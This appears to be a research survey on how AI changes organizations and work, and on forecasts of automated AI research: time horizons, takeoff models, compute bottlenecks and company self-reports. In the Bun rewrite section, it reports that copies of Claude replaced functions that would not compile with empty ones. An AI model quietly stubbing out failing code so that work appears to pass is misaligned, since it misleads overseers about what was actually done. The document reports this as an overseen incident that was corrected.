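The revenue figure is the least certain of these results, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. If ten startups in one group each earned $10,000, while in another group nine earned $10,000 and one earned $100,000, the second group's average would be 1.9 times the first's, even though only one startup did better. If Kim, Kim and Koning divided the startups evenly, the top tenth of the treated group was about 26 firms, so a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a much larger or smaller ratio. The increase in uses for AI is less sensitive to a few exceptional firms.

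The experiment is good evidence that access to AI and training in how to use it are not enough to get the most from it. It can't show how much AI itself was worth, since every startup had access to it. It also doesn't fully separate reorganization from finding more places to use AI. The field services startup rebuilt a whole chain of work, but some of the other new uses may have been ordinary task substitution that the founders had not thought of. The case studies could also have made founders more ambitious. Startups have few established processes to replace, so the same advice might do less for an old company, or even hurt it at first.

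### Early losses in American factories

Older manufacturers lost productivity when they adopted AI, according to *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Most of the AI made predictions for tasks such as finding defects, scheduling maintenance and forecasting sales. About 23 percent of plants used some form of AI by 2021.

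Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33 percent for each standard deviation of additional AI use. To separate AI's effect from other differences between plants, the economists also studied plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had people with the right skills. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44 percent for those plants. They don't consider this typical, because companies that were well prepared for AI would have adopted it anyway and probably lost much less.

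McElheran and colleagues found signs of real disruption in the early dip of a productivity J-curve, though the dip can also be partly a matter of bookkeeping. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods between production steps, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants also gave up some management practices that had worked well, such as regularly reviewing performance figures and looking for the causes of recurring problems. The loss of these practices accounts for about half of the older plants' productivity loss. The economists give the example of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone doing the same job. A forecaster scoring the factory's tasks would have had no reason to expect AI to disrupt this practice.

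Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, labor productivity grew about 2 percent more between 2017 and 2021 for each standard deviation of additional AI use. Employment grew by 0.8 percent at firms that used more AI, while it fell by 1.5 percent in manufacturing as a whole. A study of jobs over the first year or two could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one over four years. But the growth figures include only companies that survived, so they overstate the growth a company could expect when it adopted AI. The economists also didn't know exactly when each company started using AI, so they couldn't say how long the losses lasted.

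In companies with several plants, the economists estimated that labor productivity at plants without AI was 40 percent higher if other parts of the company used it. This estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44 percent loss and may be just as unrepresentative. But if even a small part of that gain is real, adding up the effects plant by plant would miss some of AI's benefit to the company.

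### Adding AI to a studio or starting with it

Video game studios show how a company can use AI widely without changing its organization. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on 20 interviews with people at American and European studios that had adopted AI. All the studios began by giving employees a chatbot. People copied information into it, copied the answer back into their work and sent the result to the next team as before.

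When studios tried to automate work that passed through several teams, they found that much of it depended on rules nobody had written down. Some employees didn't want to help document these rules. Studios made more progress when people used AI for tasks they would previously have given to another team. One product manager started using AI to write database queries, and 70 to 80 percent of them failed at first. The failure rate fell to 5 percent after several months of adding background information to shared documents that the AI could read.

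Three of the 20 studios had organized their work around AI from the beginning. They kept designs and procedures in plain text files, which employees gave to AI models to produce code and art. Small teams of generalists did work that larger studios divided among specialists, and one studio had only five technical employees. Ahmed reports that a short playable demo, which used to take four months, took four weeks. With fewer handovers, a team could find out sooner whether a game was fun and drop it if it wasn't.

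The times are estimates from people who chose to work this way, and new studios may make simpler games than large publishers do. Still, none of the older studios had reached this stage three years after ChatGPT's release. New cotton mills in North Carolina had similarly used electricity from the start. Cheaper production shifted the studios' bottleneck to finding players for their games.

Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* compares the organization of a larger group of startups, made up of companies from the startup program Y Combinator and other American startups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. Startups built around AI had 25 percent fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry. Engineers made up a 13 percent larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller. Investors valued the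 two kinds of company about equally.

Suppose an ordinary startup has 40 employees, of whom eight, or 20 percent, are managers. The equivalent AI startup would have 30 employees, of whom about five, or 17 percent, would be managers. It would be 25 percent smaller but have 36 percent fewer managers.

Founders chose which kind of company to start, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the differences. People who start AI companies may prefer small teams of engineers, and small teams need fewer managers whether or not they use AI. Similar valuations are also weak evidence that each employee produced more, because investors were especially keen on AI companies in these years. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference to what the companies sell. A company that builds AI into its product can sell legal research, for example, without employing many legal researchers. An established law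 firm that gave its lawyers the same AI would not necessarily end up staffed like that company.

### New combinations of freelance work

Freelance marketplaces make changes in the division of work easier to see because clients describe which tasks they want the same person to do. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) examined job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They work for Upwork and OpenAI, which both have a commercial interest in the subject.

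Some of the findings look like simple task substitution. People use ChatGPT heavily for writing, and postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall over two years. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit this pattern. They either lost share on Upwork and were relatively common on ChatGPT, or gained share on Upwork and were relatively uncommon on ChatGPT.

Chin and colleagues then looked at projects that required AI skills or tools, or involved improving AI output. They counted a pair of tasks as unusual if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. Unusual pairs made up 8.4 percent of task pairs in AI-related projects and 2.4 percent in other projects. In nearly all the unusual pairs in AI-related projects, both tasks had been common separately. An old task list could therefore have included both tasks without indicating that clients would want one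 person to do them together.

AI-related projects were also bigger. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. Clients who paid by the hour bought 41 percent more hours, at rates only about 1.5 percent higher. Yet AI projects contained an average of 3.35 different tasks, compared with 3.19 in other projects, so measured by task count they were only about 5 percent larger.

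None of this shows that AI made existing projects grow, because a client who wants a chatbot connected to a company's software may need more work done than one who wants a logo. Many of the unusual pairs combined an AI task with a traditional one, partly because of how the researchers chose the projects. More than 90 percent of the pairs in AI projects were familiar, and Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly changed how clients combine traditional tasks.

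### Rewriting programs that nobody would have rewritten

Task lists omit some work because it was too expensive to attempt. Software engineers have long avoided rewriting large programs from scratch, since a rewrite can occupy a team for years and leave customers with much the same product. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called such a rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that have recently done one with AI.

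Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) and Stephen Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describe two rewrites in detail. Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. It was written mostly in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. Toub led GitHub's move to Rust for the software that runs its Copilot coding agent.

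| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig before the rewrite | More than 800,000 lines of Rust afterwards |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for one or two years |
| Approach | Everything at once | One component at a time |

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust. Claude then translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them.

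For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and looked for problems in the process. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with one another's files. Later, when functions didn't compile, they replaced them with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Sumner also read much of the code, made sure the tests had run, and decided when to adopt the new version. The rewrite fixed 128 errors in the old version and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since fixed.

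GitHub's team had the same kind of task and similar tools but organized the work in almost the opposite way. Toub directed most of the rewrite, which took about three weeks of Toub's time, while teammates reviewed changes and built connections to other programming languages. Nobody read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. The team made the change in 128 steps, by InfoQ's count, and released 135 versions of the product along the way.

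Both accounts come from companies that sell the AI they used. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. But Anthropic did put the Bun rewrite to use. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of its coding tool, Claude Code, and found that it was running the Rust version. The estimates of how long people would have taken are less certain, because no one did the same work without AI.

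Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Sumner likewise thinks the Bun team would never have done it by hand and would have kept fixing errors one at a time. This makes the benefit hard to estimate from a task list. Suppose a rewrite was worth $500,000 to a company but would have cost $750,000 by hand, so the company sensibly left the program alone. If AI reduces the cost to $180,000, including the engineer's time, the company gains $320,000. The cost-share rule would give a saving of zero, because the company was spending nothing on rewrites. Counting the whole difference between the two costs would overstate the gain at $570,000, because the company would not have paid the higher price.

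Rewriting software suits AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun had more than a million automatic checks to compare the two. Engineer's Codex notes that a new product has no such standard, and that AI can miss undocumented behavior even in a rewrite. But AI can make smaller jobs worthwhile too. Most software companies keep long lists of minor faults that aren't individually worth a week of an engineer's time. If AI lets the engineer fix 10 or 20 of them in that week, the fixes justify the time, and the engineer may be just as busy as before.

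### Companies that use AI and gain little

Large companies mostly report much smaller effects. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026) summarizes several surveys from late 2025 and early 2026. In McKinsey's, 39 percent of companies said AI had increased their operating profit, and most of those thought it accounted for less than 5 percent of that profit. Deloitte found that 40 percent had reduced costs and 20 percent had increased revenue. A Wharton School survey was more positive, with 74 percent reporting a return on generative AI, but one of its authors told Schatsky that the answers were best understood as reflecting the "vibe".

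Schatsky also asked executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they considered successful. In 91 percent of these, AI automated tasks that employees used to do. The surveys are consistent with the explanation that companies gain little because they automate tasks without reorganizing, but they don't compare companies that reorganized with companies that didn't. Most companies in McKinsey's survey were still experimenting, and a company early in a J-curve would give much the same answers as one whose investment would never pay off.

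The interviews also suggest that task substitution can be worthwhile. Executives valued many of the applications for speed as well as labor savings. Merger consultants, for example, could give clients an analysis sooner. Since Schatsky found the executives through professional contacts and asked them about successes, the interviews can't show how often such projects fail.

Redesigning jobs does not guarantee better use of people's time, either. For *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2026), Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements and asked a language model to redesign 10,000 of the jobs. The redesigns reduced administration from 30.0 to 24.6 percent of working time and increased checking and assurance from 8.7 to 14.5 percent. Much of the time saved went to routine reports and monitoring. The redesigns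 were only proposals, and managers who know the work might do better.

The same advertisements provide some evidence for exposure scores. Nearly two-thirds of the variation in exposure was between tasks within the same job, so a standard description of an occupation would have missed most of it. But when Ledingham and colleagues scored each job from its own advertised tasks, the averages helped predict recruitment. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a typical group of jobs had about 10 percent fewer advertisements for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The researchers did not know which departments were using AI, so they could not tell whether AI caused the decline.

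## Forecasting the automation of AI research from tasks, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several groups have used tasks to forecast when AI will do the work of developing AI. O*NET is little help to them. The first of the 15 tasks it lists for the closest occupation, computer and information research scientists, is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an engineer at an AI company does. Forecasters have instead assumed what share of tasks AI can automate, interviewed researchers, measured AI on test tasks, or written their own task lists.

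### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, modeled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value but did not list them. In the model, the share AI can do rises with the computing power used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. AI then takes over some of the work of improving algorithms and chips, so it becomes able to do further tasks sooner. Davidson's central estimate for going from 20 to 100 percent was about three years.

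Davidson counted a task as automatable only if organizations could profitably change their workflows within about a year to let AI do it. The model therefore allows for some reorganization around each task, but 100 percent automation still means all the tasks people were already doing.

A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), skips this stage by starting from AI that has already fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that such AI would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Starting there avoids counting tasks but leaves open when full automation will arrive.

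### Interviews with researchers

For the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers what they did all day and which parts AI might take over. Their answers suggest the following ratings:

| Work | Example | How easily AI could do it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Deciding which experiments come first | Unclear |
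| Writing prototypes | Trying a change to a model's architecture | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making a system use less memory | Unclear |
| Debugging | Finding the cause of an error | Easier |
| Organizing large training runs | Dividing computing power among jobs | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for faults | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Judging whether a result confirms a hypothesis | Harder |

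All eight researchers expected automation over the next five years to center on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Two thought AI would be able to carry out experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

Eight people are too few to settle which of these views was more common, but the interviews help show why hours are a poor measure of a research task's importance. A project can depend on high-level planning, even though it takes relatively little time. One participant warned that the hours saved by automation could greatly overstate or understate its effect on research.

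### Time horizons and AI 2027

METR tests AI models directly on tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. For the first version, published in March 2025, METR collected about 170 software and research tasks, estimated how long people needed for each, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model with a one-hour horizon fails about half of one-hour tasks and completes some that are much longer.

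Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, which would take two and a half years at the faster pace and a little over four at the slower one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, relied partly on this kind of extrapolation. They extended the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding of a company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. They expected each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in early 2027 and speed up the research that produces AI able to do the rest of a researcher's job.

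The forecasts are weakest where they move from METR's tasks to a researcher's work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts adjusting a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. An AI could get better at longer and longer tasks of the first kind without getting much better at the second.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since built a model that separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run, while taste determines how much it learns from each. Once AI writes code quickly, computing power limits the number of experiments, and faster coding adds little. The first version, from December 2025, put the full automation of coding a few years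 later than the earlier forecast did, largely because the group expected partial automation to speed up research less.

### A task list for AI research

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote Epoch AI's June 2026 proposal because they thought forecasters were extending whatever trends were easiest to measure. They divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, has three parts:

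- watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting the run back on course;
- keeping large groups of chips healthy and busy;
- keeping the systems that serve models to users stable.

If two parts of a task seemed likely to be automated at very different times, Denain, Kwon and Ho split it. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
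| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

On this scale, fixing a failing training run would be rated 2 if an engineer wrote the fix with AI's suggestions, and 4 if the engineer asked AI to find and repair the fault and only approved the result.

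The ratings are the three researchers' own judgments, which they call quite subjective. They also acknowledge that the list could go out of date. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos summarizing their results if they can inform one another in other ways. More seriously, AI might make progress by routes that "just really do not resemble current human AI R&D", and a list of current human work would then miss that progress altogether.

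Averaging the ratings would also ignore how much research depends on each task. If AI did 59 of 60 tasks alone and was useless at the other, the average would be 4.9 out of 5, but research could still be far from fully automated if it depended heavily on that task.

### How much faster research would go

Imagine that AI takes over a share f of research tasks at no cost, and the researchers who did them move to the remaining tasks. If research strictly requires every task, its speed is multiplied by:

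1/(1 − f)

With ten equally large tasks and 100 researchers, ten people work on each. Once AI does nine of the tasks, all 100 people can work on the tenth and do ten times as much of it, so research goes ten times as fast.

Often, though, plenty of one kind of work partly makes up for a shortage of another. A team that can try hundreds of ideas can afford to choose them less carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far this goes. When it is below 1, the formula that Tadepalli derives for the upper limit on speed is:

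(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0, the result is the same as before, and automating 90 percent of tasks makes research at most ten times as fast. At 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the limit rises to 100 times. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for the main estimates, the limit is about 370 times.

Reorganization would change how much work is left for people. As an illustration, AI might make half of the remaining tenth unnecessary, as with the memos. Or people might have to check AI's work, which could raise what is left from 10 to 15 percent of the original total:

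| Work left for people | Speed if every task is required | Speed at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as forecast | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5%, after some tasks disappear | 20 times | 400 times |
| 15%, after new checking | 6.7 times | 44 times |

These percentages are only examples, because nobody has measured how much AI research work would disappear or appear in this way. But percentages that differ by no more than ten points of the original work produce speeds that differ by a factor of three or nine.

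Errors matter more as automation nears completion. Say a forecaster overlooks work equal to 1 percent of the total, which people still have to do:

| Share automated, according to the list | Forecast speed | Speed with the overlooked work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 or 4 times | 1.96 or 3.8 times |
| 90% | 10 or 100 times | 9.1 or 83 times |
| 99% | 100 or 10,000 times | 50 or 2,500 times |

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A rough task list would be good enough to tell when AI has passed that threshold, but it would be a poor guide to what happens between 95 and 100 percent automation, where the largest speed-ups are.

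Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. The method assumes that the number of tasks falls steadily with length. If half of the tasks that take more than one week also take more than two, and half of those take more than four, then each doubling of the time horizon halves the work left for people. The method treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. It also assumes task lengths are fixed, although a company could divide a month-long task into shorter ones and automate more of it with the same AI.

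### Running AI researchers

So far the automated tasks have been free, but a company has a limited number of chips on which to run AI. In Tadepalli's model, at an elasticity of 0.5, speed is:

1 ÷ (f²/X + h²)

Here h is the share of work left for people, and X is the amount of work AI can do, as a multiple of what all human researchers do. With f = 0.9, h = 0.1 and X = 10, research goes 11 times as fast, far short of 100. Halving the human share raises the speed only from 11 to 12, and adding the checking lowers it from 11 to about 10. Errors in the task list therefore make little difference to the speed as long as AI labor is scarce.

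Even a large speed-up may not last, because ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, doubling all the research done so far must more than double both the AI labor that the same chips supply and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. Tadepalli's central estimates are that the first grows 1.07 times as fast as needed and the second 3.45 times as fast, both with wide margins of error. Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of simulations that vary all the inputs.

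The efficiency of AI labor was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. If this is right, even a perfect list of the tasks AI can do would not reduce the larger uncertainty, which is about efficiency.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, rather than working from a task list. They roughly calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised that productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents came out, and is rising. They also stress that full automation alone would not guarantee acceleration, because diminishing returns or a shortage of data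 or computing power could still limit progress.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power both to run AI assistants and to test ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out the second use, and forecasters disagree about how much it matters.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that experiments would soon hold back any acceleration. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. They know of no good estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research, so for comparison they cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency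 had improved tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. When the ratio of salaries to computing prices rose by 1 percent, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 percent, which suggests that companies could easily replace one with the other.

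But as models grow, an informative experiment requires more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to about zero. In that case, adding researchers without running more large experiments would not speed up research.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they spent on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn the result could be "badly wrong".

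Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If thinking and computing power contribute equally, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between them means that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson finds this limit implausibly low, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson adds that progress had not slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than ten years earlier.

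Davidson also argues that reorganization would weaken the bottleneck. Economists usually estimate the elasticity over short periods, when firms have to use extra workers with their existing equipment and methods. Over longer periods, firms find methods that suit what they have most of, and the elasticity seems to be closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. Factories took decades to reorganize, but much of that delay came from replacing buildings and machines, which a software company wouldn't have to do. A company would still need to learn which small experiments predict the behavior of large models, and that may require large experiments.

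Some evidence suggests that speeding up AI progress without more computing power would be difficult. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and test. For example, Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that were 30 times larger, so small experiments would have greatly understated its value. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that past software progress came while computing power was growing quickly, so estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips.

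The bottleneck changes the earlier calculation a great deal. This table uses Davidson's assumption of equal contributions and holds computing power for experiments fixed. The middle column repeats the two speeds from before, for research labor alone:

| Work left for people | Increase in research labor | Speed of progress, elasticity about 0.7 | Speed of progress, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
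| 10% | 10 or 100 times | 2.4 or 3.9 times | 3.2 or 10 times |
| 5% | 20 or 400 times | 2.9 or 4.6 times | 4.5 or 20 times |
| 15% | 6.7 or 44 times | 2.2 or 3.4 times | 2.6 or 6.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.7, halving the work left for people speeds up progress from 3.9 to 4.6 times its old rate. If researchers instead found a way to work with fewer large experiments, raising the elasticity to 1, progress would go from 3.9 to 10 times its old rate. A task list could be exactly right about which work AI can do and still miss this kind of reorganization, because the tasks would keep the same names.

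Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective computing power for training within a year. In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments to settle the question because the existing data were so poor. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* objects that experiments in the next year or two would use AI that can do only part of the work. Returns could diminish with such AI even if AI that did all of the work would set off an acceleration.

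### Measures that need no list of tasks

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to measure the automation of AI research, including several that don't require anyone to rate tasks:

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing AI and reviewing its output | A change in company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same research | Funding, hiring conditions or a new strategy |
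| Computing costs as a share of research spending | A rising share | Bigger training runs or more expensive chips |
| How companies divide computing power | More for AI agents inside the company, relative to customers | Changes in efficiency or in the market |

Computing's share of research spending is the easiest measure to calculate from company accounts, but it is a poor measure of automation at present. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. If a company spent $1 billion each on research computing and research staff, and the first quadrupled while the second doubled, computing's share would rise from 50 to 67 percent in a year, even if AI did none of the research.

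Headcount could mislead in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks, as in the O-ring model. A breakdown by team and seniority would be more informative than the total, since a company could stop hiring junior engineers while employing more people to choose experiments.

Records of how researchers spend their time would be the best evidence of reorganization. For example, a researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week writing code might now spend four, plus 12 reviewing code from AI. A task list from before the change would show the 16 hours saved on coding, while a time record would also show that 12 of those hours had gone into new work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities. It would miss thinking away from the computer, and many employees would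 object to it. The company would also have to keep updating the categories, or new kinds of work could be recorded under old names.

Data on how a company divides its computing power would help detect changes that time records miss. If a company replaced a few large experiments with thousands of small ones, its researchers might spend their days much as before, but records of the size and purpose of each computing job would show the change. They would also show whether AI agents were using chips that had previously run experiments. Companies already track this for planning but regard it as commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into figures for the whole industry.

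Most of these measures record automation only after it has happened, and they may barely show the most important change. If people did only the last 2 percent of the work, and research could not proceed without it, research could go at most 50 times as fast as before. Automating that work would remove this limit and leave computing power as the main constraint, but the time records would show a change of only two percentage points.

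## What AI has changed in research so far, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026, AI could do more research tasks than most forecasters had predicted over the previous few years, but it was far less clear how much faster research was going. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

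### What AI can do on set tasks

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If the horizon had kept doubling every four to seven months, as it had earlier, it would have reached between seven and 32 hours over those 20 months. A forecast based on the four-month doubling time was nearly right, while one based on the seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of almost four. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

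*AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most forecasters underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most. He predicted that models would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94 percent by September.

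AI improves fastest on tests like FrontierMath, where a computer can check the answers, because developers can train a model by rewarding it for each success. This is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes months to show. METR also tested models on some tasks of this kind, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

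Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI tested AI agents on a complete piece of research. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, and they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the improvement in the paper. If the paper's technique had raised a model's score from 60 to 70, for example, the agents' best technique would have raised it to 61.5. The test covered only one technique, and the figure could be very different for another. But Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet do the jobs of Epoch AI's staff.

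So far, the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 seem to have been right that AI would take over coding before it could choose research directions.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmarks and records of how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A benchmark estimate of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes for OpenAI's employees.

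Part of this gap may come from how people use AI. An engineer who could hand over a day's work may prefer to hand it over in ten small pieces and check each one. Employees also don't choose tasks at random, and a company may count a result as a failure because somebody changed their mind about what they wanted. Still, factors of 33 and 41 are large, and they suggest that a benchmark time horizon is a poor guide to how much of a real project someone can hand over.

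### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and collected 246 tasks from open-source projects the developers knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent.

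METR had also asked economists and machine learning researchers for forecasts, and both groups predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent. These specialists overestimated how much AI was helping in the same year that most forecasters underestimated what it would be able to do. The trial was small and used the tools of early 2025, and its participants already knew their programs so well that an assistant had little to add.

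METR started a larger trial with 57 developers in August 2025 and published the data in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

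This can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two hours out of ten, or 20 percent. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving is half an hour out of seven, or about 7 percent.

Asking people how much AI helps them isn't a good substitute, as the first trial showed. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued in early 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence because it had few participants and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion about risk, but based on other evidence.

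### What AI companies report about themselves

Three leading companies have described how AI affects their own research:

| Company | How it uses AI | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AI writes most production code, but people steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes | No significant speed-up |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI agents work 3.1 days for each day a researcher works | A meaningful speed-up, but smaller than the growth in AI use |
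| Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive | About twice as fast, by METR's estimate |

DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end. The technology site Decrypt reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organization.

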